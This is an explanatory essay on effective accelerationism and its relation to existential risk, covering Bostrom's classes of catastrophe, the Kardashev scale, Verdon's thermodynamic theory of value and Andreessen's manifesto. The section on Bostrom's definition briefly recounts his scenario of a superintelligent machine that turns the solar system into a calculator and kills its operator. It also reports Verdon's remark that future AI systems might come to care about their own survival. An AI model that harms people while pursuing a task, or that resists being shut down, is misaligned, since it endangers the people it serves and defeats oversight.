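# Effective accelerationism and existential risk: the view that the real catastrophe is a civilization that stops growing

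## What existential risk means, and where effective accelerationism came from

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), to advance as fast as possible because they believe growth in intelligence and energy use is good. They oppose most AI regulation and trust competition in open markets to deal with AI's dangers better than governments would. Some also believe that the worst fate for a civilization is to stop growing permanently, and that human extinction would be a smaller loss than that, provided other minds continued the growth.

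That last step sets them against the people who study existential risk, most of whom treat human extinction as the central example of a disaster to prevent. But the field has always defined existential risk more broadly than extinction, and it listed a permanent halt in progress as a catastrophe twenty years before e/acc had a name.

### Bostrom's definition and its four classes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its standard meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. He called a danger endurable if its victims can recover from it or find ways of living with it, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them beyond recovery. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal,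 meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom's definition depends on the word "permanently". He excluded a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that people who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the earth, which looks very much like a permanent constraint on humanity's potential. The objection has some force against Bostrom's wording. It also shows how much the definition leaves to the reader's own idea of "potential", and e/acc later supplied its own.

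Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes in 2002, then renamed them and defined them more precisely in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The 2002 version uses the concept of "posthumanity", a condition with capacities far beyond those of present humans, while the 2013 version uses "technological maturity", roughly the point at which a civilization has nearly all the economic productivity and control over nature it could ever have. The two lists match closely but not perfectly.

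| Name in 2002 | Name in 2013 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Intelligent life from Earth dies out before its time |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Humans live on but never reach the higher stage |
| Shriek | Flawed realization | Civilization reaches the higher stage but achieves only a sliver of what was possible and desirable |
| Whimper | Subsequent ruination | Civilization reaches the higher stage in good shape and later loses what made it valuable |

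Among the causes of a crunch, Bostrom listed a collapse that leaves survivors without easily accessible coal, oil and minerals, and technical problems that prove too hard to solve. He also imagined a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and stops progress permanently, using surveillance or mind control to prevent its overthrow. An e/acc writer could share that concern. Bostrom also warned that economic and technological progress may be less inevitable than it looks, since in many places it has stalled or reversed for long periods.

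He did not worry much about a crunch, though, which he judged far less probable than a bang. He wanted people to keep the possibility in mind without letting it dominate their thinking, and to reconsider if development slowed substantially. Part of his disagreement with e/acc is therefore about likelihood, since the movement's founders believe that regulators and advocates of AI safety are trying to bring about a slowdown now. Evidence could settle whether that belief is correct.

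The remaining difference between Bostrom's view and e/acc's lies in the word "potential". In 2013 Bostrom spoke of the potential for "desirable" future development and left open what is desirable. E/acc defines it as capturing energy and spreading intelligence. Two of Bostrom's own scenarios show how the views conflict. In one, engineers ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the other, colonists race across space, and selection favours those who put all their resources into sending out more colonists, until the race has used up the resources of the cosmos. Bostrom counted both as existential disasters, though both would score very high if measured only by energy captured.

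The older literature also contains an argument for hurrying. Bostrom noticed that if "desirable" means good for the people now alive, then even a perfectly smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would have died by then. He thought that whether to define "desirable" this way was a deep problem about value, and he did not try to resolve it.

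### The Kardashev scale

E/acc took its yardstick from radio astronomy. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev asked how strong a signal from another civilization would have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to pick it up. The answer ran to such enormous powers that he sorted hypothetical civilizations into three types by the energy they could command. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, quotes the original definitions, which in watts come to the following:

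- Type I has a technological level close to that of Earth in 1964, at about 4 × 10¹² watts.
- Type II can harness the energy its own star gives off, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts.
- Type III commands energy on the scale of its own galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

Civilizations of the second and third types could broadcast across space, while those of the first type, like humanity, could only listen. Kardashev estimated that if humanity's power use grew by 1% a year, it would match the Sun's output in about 3,200 years and the galaxy's in about 5,800.

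The Kardashev scale sorts civilizations by how much power they use, without ranking them by merit. Its cut-offs were mainly an aid to the imagination. Valentin Ivanov, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory, said in Space.com's *The Kardashev scale* that he was almost tempted to call the comparisons a publicity stunt. Kardashev himself later suggested other measures, including the mass of what a civilization has built and the volume of information it holds. E/acc's founders chose to single out power and to treat more of it as better.

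The American astronomer Carl Sagan refined the scale in 1973. He put Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts and added a tenth of a type for every tenfold increase in power. Later writers turned his steps into a formula that usually goes under his name:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is a civilization's power use in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that number is 13.3, and subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives K = 0.73. K rises slowly because the scale is logarithmic. It was about 0.58 in 1800, 0.61 in 1900 and 0.71 in 2000, and if power use grew 1% a year, K would reach 1.0 only in the 2600s.

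Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who co-founded e/acc, uses a third threshold for Type I, as does the physicist Michio Kaku. It is the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 1.12 on Sagan's formula. Humanity passed Kardashev's threshold long ago and now uses about five times that much power, but it would need 500 times its present power to reach Sagan's threshold and about 8,500 times to reach Verdon's. Whether humanity has reached Type I therefore depends on the definition, and Nielsen complains that people who talk of Type I seldom make clear whether they mean Kardashev's original or a later embellishment. For e/acc, the exact threshold matters less than moving up the scale, and Verdon describes the movement's aim as climbing the "Kardashev gradient".

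### From Twitter to the mainstream

Effective accelerationism was launched in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, tweeted "Introducing effective accelerationism". He described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that other users responded with enthusiasm, criticism and bafflement. Four pseudonymous writers, Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle, produced the first newsletter. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), published that July, was the fullest early statement of the movement's doctrine. It sets out in point form an argument that runs from the thermodynamics of life to the value of growth.

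The founders got to know each other by talking on Twitter. In a live audio conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, preserved in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled evenings there discussing the meaning of life with a few other anonymous users. He said physics had pulled him out of the nihilism of thinking that nothing has a point because the universe will end in heat death. The group bonded over shared dislikes. They mocked effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others and has focused much of its effort on the dangers of AI. They also mocked AI safety and what Jezos called the "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control the lives of others.

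The name combines effective altruism with accelerationism, a term associated with the British philosopher Nick Land. From the 1990s on, Land described capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society, and argued that people should intensify it rather than restrain it. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits him in a note with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and its account of history ends, like his, in a "technocapital singularity". Land wrote about the break-up of the human species with something like relish, but Jezos and bayeslord present the same process as an advance for conscious life, whatever body it takes, and invite the reader to help bring it about.

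The movement gained wealthy supporters and wide attention in 2023. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their social media profiles, and in October Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which several newspapers read as a statement of the movement's views. In November the board of OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then rehired him. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* says the phrase entered the mainstream during that episode, and dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's old impulses. In December Forbes reported that Beff Jezos was Verdon, a Canadian who had worked on quantum computing at Google, after a forensic centre at the University of Colorado Denver compared the voices and found a match.

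The movement also has names for its opponents. A "doomer" expects AI to end in disaster. A "decel", according to Studio Dirt's glossary, is a decelerationist or an advocate of degrowth, the planned reduction of energy and material use in rich countries. The word is misleading because a person can want to slow down one technology and still want the economy as a whole to grow, as many AI-safety researchers do.

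It is harder to say where e/acc stands in 2026. After Donald Trump won the 2024 American election, several technology figures welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation, and one of them, the Zynga founder Mark Pincus, invoked effective accelerationism by name. Verdon himself now attends the other side's events. Hsu's *AI Summer 2026* describes the Berkeley conferences Hsu attended that season, including Manifest, where he interviewed Verdon for a documentary. Verdon told him that worry about AI was the only ideology in the Bay Area when he arrived a little over three years before, that e/acc had supplied the antithesis, and that it was time for a synthesis. This is a founder's account of his own success and should be read with some skepticism. His current fears are more telling. He said the greatest danger was a wide gap in AI capability, with one company or country so far ahead that it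 could dominate the rest. His remedy is to spread the technology through open-source release.

### Two separate claims

Supporters and critics of e/acc both tend to conflate two claims. One is a forecast that AI is unlikely to kill everyone, and the other is a value judgement that human extinction would not be the worst outcome. If p is the probability that AI causes human extinction and L is the size of the loss if it does, the expected loss is p × L. The forecast implies that p is small. The value judgement implies that L is smaller than the loss from permanent stagnation, though not necessarily zero. Either claim gives some reason to press ahead with AI, but a person can hold one without the other. An engineer may think extinction is the worst outcome imaginable but very improbable, while a reader of Land may expect machines to displace humanity and not mind.

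On LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, a commenter in the discussion *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* objected that accepting that minds could run on silicon does not mean accepting an AI that murders everyone. The commenter added that Jezos himself did not expect such an outcome, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less than a world with more. The objection is fair, but the reason attributed to Jezos is strange, because a bad outcome can still happen unless something steers the world towards good ones. The commenter recognized this and said the real disagreement was over whether markets inherently align AI. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* appeals to thermodynamics and evolution instead, arguing that there is no need to fear unconscious "zombie" intelligences because conscious ones will outcompete them. Without some such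 premise, the forecast that AI will not kill everyone has to be supported by evidence about AI systems.

Verdon gave Hsu evidence of that kind. He said that people who fear AI picture it as a greedy human that evolved to guard against threats, whereas present systems, which start up, read their notes, do some work and shut down, have little or no interest in their own survival. He granted that this could change. If it did, he thought, humans who talked of unplugging machines and bombing data centres would help to cause the war they feared. His forecast therefore depends on how companies build future systems.

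Hsu put to Verdon the view of someone attached to the human body, who thinks nothing could make up for the disappearance of humans. Verdon replied that evolution gave people that attachment, since ancestors without it would have left no descendants, and that morality should take a standpoint outside the evolutionary contest and be neutral about what a mind is made of. He said that humans who stay as they are will lose fitness and die out, that others will change their genes or merge with machines, and that some minds will be wholly synthetic. He said he was at peace with all of these paths. His allies need not all agree, since the founding text ascribes posthumanism only to "parts of e/acc", naming Beff, and commits the movement as a whole only to the weaker position of having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

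Tests of how AI systems behave can raise or lower p, so an accelerationist who relies on a low p ought to slow down if the tests go badly. An accelerationist who relies on a low L has no such reason to slow down, because no test of an AI system could show how much the end of humanity would matter.

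## The accelerationist case: growth is the good, and a civilization that stops growing dies

Anyone who thinks permanent stagnation would be worse than human extinction needs an account of value that ranks the two that way. Jezos and bayeslord tried to derive one from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). Verdon, who writes as Jezos, has restated it several times since, and in later versions he also addresses what growth is good for, which the notes do not cover.

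### From thermodynamics to free markets

The notes come as loose bullet points. Put in order, the argument has six steps:

1. Life began when matter with an outside source of energy rearranged itself so as to capture free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. Jezos and bayeslord take this from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls the process dissipative adaptation. They add that the universe makes a future exponentially more likely the more free energy its matter captures and turns into entropy (roughly, waste heat and disorder).
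2. Living things copy themselves because more copies burn more free energy. Evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
3. Intelligence speeds this up. An animal that can spot patterns finds new food within its own lifetime, without waiting generations for evolution to adapt it. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale.
4. Intelligent agents form larger organisms, such as companies and states, which compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources towards the ones that are useful to civilization as a whole, so capitalism is itself a kind of intelligence.
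5. A system like this has to keep adapting, and it adapts faster the more variety it contains. Central control suppresses variety, so in the long run it loses to competition.
6. People should therefore speed the process up. They should let markets find the uses of new technology, and build machines that can carry intelligence beyond biology and beyond the solar system, since most free energy lies out there.

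England's own hypothesis is a good deal more modest than the use the founders make of it. But the politics comes mostly from the claim about variety, and for that they lean on the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In its simplest form the theorem covers a population of types that multiply at different rates r, and it gives the speed at which the average rate rises:

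d r̄ / dt = Var(r)

Var(r) is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms growing 2% a year and the other half of firms growing 4%. The average is 3% and the variance is 0.01², so at first the average climbs by about 0.01 percentage points a year, as the faster firms take up a larger share. If the two halves instead grow at 0% and 6%, the average is still 3%, but it climbs nine times as fast. A regulator who makes all the firms behave alike stops the average from climbing.

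Fisher's theorem applies to a population, such as many separate firms trying different things, where the failures shrink without dragging down the successes. It does not cover a risk that all the firms share. Hsu made a similar point to Verdon, saying that people who fear AI would happily accept as much variety as they could get, so long as the chance of its going terribly wrong for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because disruptive inventions also come from the extremes, and cutting off the extremes freezes the present system in place. He may well be right about some rules, but Fisher's theorem does not show that regulators can never cut off only the harmful extreme. Since the 1980s only two laboratories have held the world's known stocks of smallpox, and it is hard to name an invention that this restriction has prevented.

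The founders also argue that central control works badly. Planners use crude models and get incomplete information about a system so chaotic that small errors grow quickly. Total surveillance would not solve this, because no model simple enough for a human to understand could capture what it recorded. A hierarchy is also fragile, since whoever corrupts the top controls the rest. Verdon later told John Greer, who was working on the same documentary as Hsu, that he used to want no centralization at all but now thinks some balance is best. Because so little information reaches the top, he said, only a little control should come back down, as when a central bank makes a single choice for a whole economy. He still wants no AI regulation for now, but under this version of the argument some future rule could be acceptable.

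In the last step of the argument, Jezos and bayeslord ask people to follow the "will of the universe", but a tendency in nature, however strong, does not by itself give anyone a reason to help it along. A reader commenting beneath *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrated the problem with an imagined doctor who follows the same advice and declines to treat a woman's cancer, on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back.

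It is hard to know how literally to take this part. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes Jezos boasting that his side is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". But in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, a December 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Verdon says the movement likes to leave people unsure whether it is serious. A few minutes earlier, he states the core belief much more plainly, saying that the process of adaptation that produced us is good and we should keep it going. This version openly presents the belief as a value judgement rather than as the result of an equation.

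Many supporters seem to hold the conclusion without the derivation. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) endorses aligning with the will of the universe but suggests that explaining how life arises will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. A sympathetic critic writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, guesses that most people who adopt the label only mean that AI will be a good tool for humanity. The founders' practical programme would suit such people well enough. Set out in another early post, which Fridman read aloud to Verdon, it has four aims: harness more energy (at first through nuclear fission), increase human flourishing through policies that favour population and economic growth, create artificial general intelligence, and learn to travel between planets and stars. The second aim, human flourishing, plays no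 part in the six steps.

### Persistence, fuel and pleasure

Verdon gave his fullest account of value in his interview with Hsu at Manifest, a forecasting festival that opened on 12 June 2026, according to *Come to Manifest 2026*. He said the aim is persistence. In his account, things last by predicting their surroundings well enough to avoid fatal surprises. As those surroundings get more complicated, they have to get smarter, which takes more free energy. The free energy a civilization captures is therefore a good measure of its progress, and the Kardashev scale quantifies it. He summed up his goal as maximizing the "coherence time" of civilization, a quantum physics term for how long a system holds its state.

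Hsu offered a test to go with this. Alien visitors today would find apes who have built some cities and put a few objects into orbit. Later visitors might find the inhabitants capturing half the Sun's output, about ten trillion times what humanity uses now. Verdon agreed that this fairly described e/acc's goal. The test does not measure whether the inhabitants are happy.

In Verdon's theory, pleasure and pain are only signals of how likely something is to persist. Pain signals that an animal is more likely to die, and the pain of a break-up signals that a person's chance of passing on genes or ideas has dropped. Because these signals are noisy and biased, he thinks ethics should aim at persistence itself. He is arguing against hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure and the least suffering. He attributes this view to effective altruists,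 though he admits he doesn't know whether they all hold it.

His main objection is that maximizing pleasure ends in wireheading, where people stimulate the brain's reward system directly and stop doing anything else. He told Fridman that slot machines, endless TikTok, and taking drugs with a virtual-reality headset on are false solutions to a badly chosen optimization problem, which feel good in the short term and lead to "decay and death". This is a good objection to the view that only pleasure is worth having, and philosophers have made versions of it for decades. But it gives no reason to value free energy instead. People who refuse to wirehead generally want to have friends, gain knowledge, or do something real, and hardly any of them refuse because wireheading uses too little energy.

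The gauge theory also has a gap, because what a feeling evolved to do does not settle why it matters. Pain probably evolved because it kept animals alive, yet a patient under the dentist's drill wants the anaesthetic even though it won't help the tooth. Verdon seems to accept this when he is not defending the theory. He told Hsu that suffering is not objective from the standpoint of physics. But later in the same conversation he compared two ways of adapting humans to Mars, either letting millions be born there so that the few who could cope would survive, or engineering the right genes in advance. He objected to natural selection because the rest would "suffer and die".

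If the goal is for civilization to persist, it also matters what persists. Verdon approaches this question through the mutual information between the present and the future, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. He sees a trade-off, because a civilization that stands still stops fitting its changing environment, but one that changes very fast loses its connection with what it set out to preserve. He did not say how much of the present has to remain for the future to count as our survival, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to be replaced.

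Nor is persistence the only thing he wants. Near the end of the interview he called the total intelligence of civilization "the ultimate good" and gave a formula for it:

total intelligence = power in watts × intelligence per watt

Verdon's company, Extropic, is working on the second factor, and he talked of a 10,000-fold improvement. If Extropic achieved that, civilization could have 10,000 times as much intelligence without moving up the Kardashev scale. In Verdon's account, persistence, captured energy and intelligence usually rise together, but one can increase without the others. Cyanobacteria, for example, have lasted more than two billion years without becoming noticeably more intelligent. Anyone who treats stagnation as the great disaster should therefore specify which of the three has to stop growing.

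Verdon brings AI into the argument with a simple model of discovery, in which breakthroughs arrive at random. If N minds work in parallel and each averages λ breakthroughs a year, civilization averages Nλ a year, so doubling the number of minds doubles the rate. AI could make N very large. The model leaves out the possibility that λ falls as the easy discoveries run out, even though Verdon's own example is nuclear fusion, a problem that many clever people have worked on without solving.

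### Two kinds of free energy

For scientific backing Verdon points to Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist known for the free-energy principle. This is a theory of how organisms perceive and act, and *free energy* does not mean fuel in it. As *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) explains, the principle treats perception, action and learning as ways of reducing the mismatch between an organism's model and the world. In symbols:

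F = E_q[−log p(x | z)] + D_KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here x is what the organism observes and z is the hidden cause it is trying to guess. The first term is large when the observations are surprising given the organism's beliefs q. The second grows as those beliefs move away from its initial beliefs p. In thermodynamics, free energy is F = U − TS, where U is a system's energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. Friston's quantity is similar in that it can also be written as an average energy minus an entropy. But it measures error, which an organism keeps low, while Verdon's free energy is fuel that a civilization should capture as much of as it can.

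Verdon bridges the two by arguing that systems which predict well also capture more fuel. That seems plausible for animals such as foxes, but it does not follow from the mathematics alone. In a well-known puzzle, critics of Friston point out that an animal that wanted only to avoid surprise could sit in a dark room forever. Friston usually answers that the animal's model already includes the expectation of being fed, so starving in the dark would surprise it. The puzzle is still awkward for e/acc, because the dark room resembles the stagnant civilization that the movement fears. Verdon faults his opponents for wanting to reduce their uncertainty about the future, so he needs Friston's work on curiosity more than the work on avoiding surprise.

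Verdon told Hsu that he had teamed up with people from Friston's lab and that they had work coming out. No joint paper seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The closest published work, *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026), is by other researchers. It proposes free energy, in the physical sense, as the natural unit for comparing value between agents, which is similar to Verdon's idea. But it treats Friston's principle as a theory of perception and belief, on the "is" side of the divide between facts and values, and adds a separate layer for goals. If that division is correct, Verdon's collaborators can help him describe how minds work, but he will need another basis for claims about what ought to be done.

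### What counts as a catastrophe

The phrase "existential risk" does not appear in the 2022 notes. Jezos and bayeslord come closest in a remark about people who would keep humanity in its current state, in "static equilibrium", which they call "a recipe for catastrophic failure". "Equilibrium" is ambiguous here. A body in thermodynamic equilibrium with its surroundings is dead, but an economy that uses the same amount of power every year is not in that kind of equilibrium. Neither is a healthy adult, who stops growing at about eighteen and then runs on roughly 100 watts for the next sixty years. Life needs a steady supply of free energy, but the claim that it needs an ever larger supply requires further argument.

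None of the movement's leading writers seems to have redefined existential risk as stagnation, so the claim that stagnation is the real catastrophe has to be pieced together from what e/acc's founders say about growth and death. Verdon did use the term with Fridman, but he meant the concentration of AI in the hands of a few companies and a government, who might use it to control everyone else. He called this "the darkest timeline" and thought it far more likely than anything in the Terminator films. A permanent world tyranny already fits Bostrom's wording, so this is hardly a redefinition. According to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a hostile account, accelerationists and effective altruists differ most in how likely they think the existential risks from AI are.

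Effective accelerationists make this case mostly in slogans. Verdon told Fridman that the options are "to grow or die". The critic at the Foundation for American Innovation summarized the whole view as "expand or die". By June 2026 the phrase was "accelerate or die", which Hsu used as a chapter title in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. The investor Joe Lonsdale had already used it in the title of an earlier interview, *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. For Verdon, "die" can mean losing to faster rivals, succumbing to a disaster that better technology would have stopped, or missing a future that was within reach.

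### Three meanings of "die"

When Verdon says that a civilization that stops growing dies, he most often means that it loses to its rivals. Hsu asked him to imagine a world in which one region slows AI down and another lets it develop unchecked, and both men expected the slower region to become irrelevant. Verdon applies the same logic to individuals. He said that someone who retreats to a bunker for fear of AI drops out of the gene pool and the culture, while someone who builds useful technology earns money and status and passes more on. "You just get faded out," he said of those who fall behind, which is much milder than death. Hsu joked that one can always join the Amish, but they are a counterexample to Verdon's claim about genes, since they reject much of modern technology and have large families.

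In this sense, stagnation is bad only for the laggard. Others keep civilization growing, so by e/acc's own measure nothing has gone wrong. Verdon told Fridman that he is "for death", because companies, empires and people that never die grow rigid and block whatever would replace them. If everyone slowed down together, nobody would fall behind, so rivalry gives each competitor a reason to hurry without giving humanity as a whole one. Arms races work the same way, and few people think an arms race shows that the weapons are good for the world.

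The case is different if an asteroid destroys the civilization. Verdon described two versions of Earth to Hsu, one that keeps accelerating and one that a central authority has frozen. The solar system moves up and down through the plane of the galaxy, and he expects more asteroids when it next re-enters the plane. In his scenario, the accelerating Earth can protect itself, but people on the frozen Earth have convinced themselves that asteroids aren't worth thinking about, and they perish. This would be a catastrophe for everyone, including people who care only about human survival, so this version of the slogan ought to trouble an opponent of e/acc most.

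How much it should trouble them depends on how long the stagnation lasts. Suppose that disasters which a stalled civilization cannot survive arrive at random, once every million years on average. Its chance of lasting t years is then

e^(−t / 1,000,000)

which comes to 37% after a million years and about 0.005% after ten million. Permanent stagnation is a death sentence, if a slow one. A pause of fifty years adds a risk of about one in 20,000. The rate of one in a million is only for illustration, but the contrast survives any rate low enough to be consistent with our having got this far. The argument also has a stopping point. A civilization that perfected asteroid defence and then stopped growing would be safe from asteroids, and would have no need to leave Earth on the Sun's account for something like a billion years. What protects people from a particular disaster is a particular technology.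 General growth may be the best way to get it, but growth can also bring new dangers of its own.

A civilization can miss its future without anyone being killed. The 2022 notes already include a warning about leaving huge benefits behind, and Verdon told Fridman that humanity faces a choice between building AI and settling other planets with its help, and a hard cutoff that leaves "all the potential upside on the table". People now alive would go without cures and longer lives. They might also get along less well, since Verdon thinks people cooperate far more when they are not fighting over a shrinking pie. The future humans whom a larger civilization could have supported would lose too, and he says we have a responsibility to them. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people who never exist can lose anything. Someone who measures value by energy can avoid the problem, because on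 that measure uncaptured sunlight is a loss whether or not anyone exists to miss it.

This is the meaning closest to Bostrom's permanent stagnation, and it makes stagnation a catastrophe for civilization as a whole. It also relies on a forecast. Verdon refuses to estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone because, he argues, the world is too chaotic for anyone to calculate it. Yet he describes the benefits of AI as too large to imagine and treats losing them as the greater danger. If chaos rules out estimates of the downside, he should be just as modest about the upside. He replies that the laws of physics favour growth, and that these laws are the only starting assumption anyone is entitled to. But even if the universe favours growth in general, many civilizations could still be destroyed by powerful technologies they built.

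Verdon's view of history raises another difficulty for his warning. He told Hsu that progress is inevitable and that nobody can stop it, and he told Fridman that thermodynamics is like gravity, which people may disbelieve but cannot disobey. If that is right, progress does not need a movement to support it, civilization as a whole cannot stagnate, and only the laggards have anything to fear. Verdon leaves himself some room by describing the tendency to grow as statistical and allowing for setbacks. He also fears a world government that shuts AI down everywhere, which would stop progress. His warning to humanity as a whole therefore depends on such a government being possible and lasting long enough for the asteroid to arrive.

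## Degrowth, sustainability and precaution as civilizational suicide

Many people who fear stagnation want growth because it makes human lives longer and richer, not because it serves the will of the universe. They think that people who try to restrain it do enormous harm. The best-known statement of this view is Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He accuses elites of a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people, less energy and more death, which is much the same as accusing them of civilizational suicide, though he does not use the word "suicide".

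### Growth for human reasons

Andreessen wrote that societies, "like sharks, grow or die", and that "everything good is downstream of growth". He named three sources of growth: more people, more use of natural resources, and better technology. He argued that only technology can sustain growth forever, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources have sharp limits. He expected that without growth, people would fight over a fixed supply of goods, and society would decay, collapse and die.

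The economic part of this argument is fairly ordinary. Faster, Please!'s *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* defends it by quoting the economists Paul Krugman and Gregory Mankiw, who both regard long-run growth as the main thing that makes a country better off. Neither was claiming that a society without growth dies. Andreessen quotes another economist, Paul Collier, who called lack of growth "a kill-all", but Collier was writing about the world's poorest countries, where even advocates of degrowth want growth.

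The Techno-Optimist Manifesto opens with a passage by the writer Marian Tupy that counts against its claim that societies, like sharks, "grow or die." Tupy points out that humans were foragers for 290,000 of their 300,000 years, and that progress remained painfully slow even after farming began. Those people led hard lives and lost many of their children, but the species survived most of its history with hardly any growth.

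Andreessen blames a "demoralization campaign" that he says has gone on for six decades under various names. His list starts with "existential risk" and "sustainability" and ends with "de-growth" and "the limits of growth". He groups together people who disagree with one another. Bostrom counted permanent stagnation among the existential catastrophes. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, also on the list, include a target of at least 7% annual economic growth for the least developed countries. Degrowth is the only idea on the list whose supporters directly ask rich countries to produce less.

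Andreessen differs from e/acc on what growth is for. He puts the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top of his "patron saints", and borrows Nick Land's image of technology and capital as a single machine, but he insists that the machine "serves us". He wants a thousand times more energy because it would let more people live, and live better. He would therefore have to call it a failure if AI replaced humanity and went on to capture half the Sun's output, an outcome Verdon would have to call a success by his own measure.

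Andreessen's argument therefore depends on the forecast that AI is unlikely to kill everyone, because he cannot argue that human extinction would matter less than stagnation. In the manifesto, he offers little support for this forecast beyond asserting that people will always be the masters of technology. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no evolved drive to survive.

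Unlike Andreessen, other techno-optimists prioritize human choice over growth. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economist Noah Smith says he likes technology because it gives people more of what they want. He accepts a shrinking population if people want fewer children, whereas Andreessen lists depopulation among his enemies. Smith adds that a society's collective choice can override what its individual members want, so a vote to stop growing would not automatically satisfy him.

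Andreessen does not seem to have revised the argument since. In August 2025 his venture capital firm, a16z, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates friendly to the AI industry. On 1 January 2026 the firm reposted the episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto.

### "A form of murder"

The manifesto's most notorious claim is that when people die because AI was slowed down, their deaths are "a form of murder". The claim depends on Andreessen's belief that AI could prevent many common causes of death, among which he mentions car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire.

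The comparison between slowing AI down and murder has some merit, even though murder normally requires an intention to kill and people who want to slow AI down do not want anyone to die. Most of us think it is worse to prevent a rescue than to fail to attempt one. A man who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns has done something much worse than a bystander who stays on the beach, and an official who blocks a life-saving medicine seems a little like the first man.

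But the official often cannot tell whether the medicine saves lives. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. In other countries it caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children. Kelsey could not have known in advance whether her delay would prevent harm or only keep a harmless drug from patients.

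The murder claim also leaves out the people AI could kill. If foreseeable deaths from delay count as murder, so do foreseeable deaths from releasing a dangerous system too early, and the charge can be made against either side.

### What closing the reactors cost

Andreessen's best evidence is nuclear power. He calls the failure to deploy it on a large scale perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He blames the precautionary principle, which he claims was invented to stop nuclear power.

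That history is doubtful. German officials developed the precautionary principle in the early 1970s, largely to deal with air pollution. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed on a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the new activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that strong versions defeat themselves, because precautions such as closing a nuclear reactor carry risks too.

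Seventeen reactors produced about a quarter of Germany's electricity before the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Germany closed eight of them within months, a ninth in 2015 and a tenth in 2017. To estimate the effects of these closures, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, gathered hourly data on German power plants from 2010 to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each plant's hourly output from demand, weather, fuel prices and other factors, then ran it with and without the closures. It is more reasonable to treat the difference between the two runs as the effect of the closures because the Fukushima accident prompted them, rather than any change in the German electricity market.

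Coal plants and net imports filled most of the gap. The three economists put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from air pollution deaths. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their figure of 1,100 excess deaths a year. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, local air pollution rose by around 12% and accounted for $8.7 billion of the total, or roughly $8 million per death.

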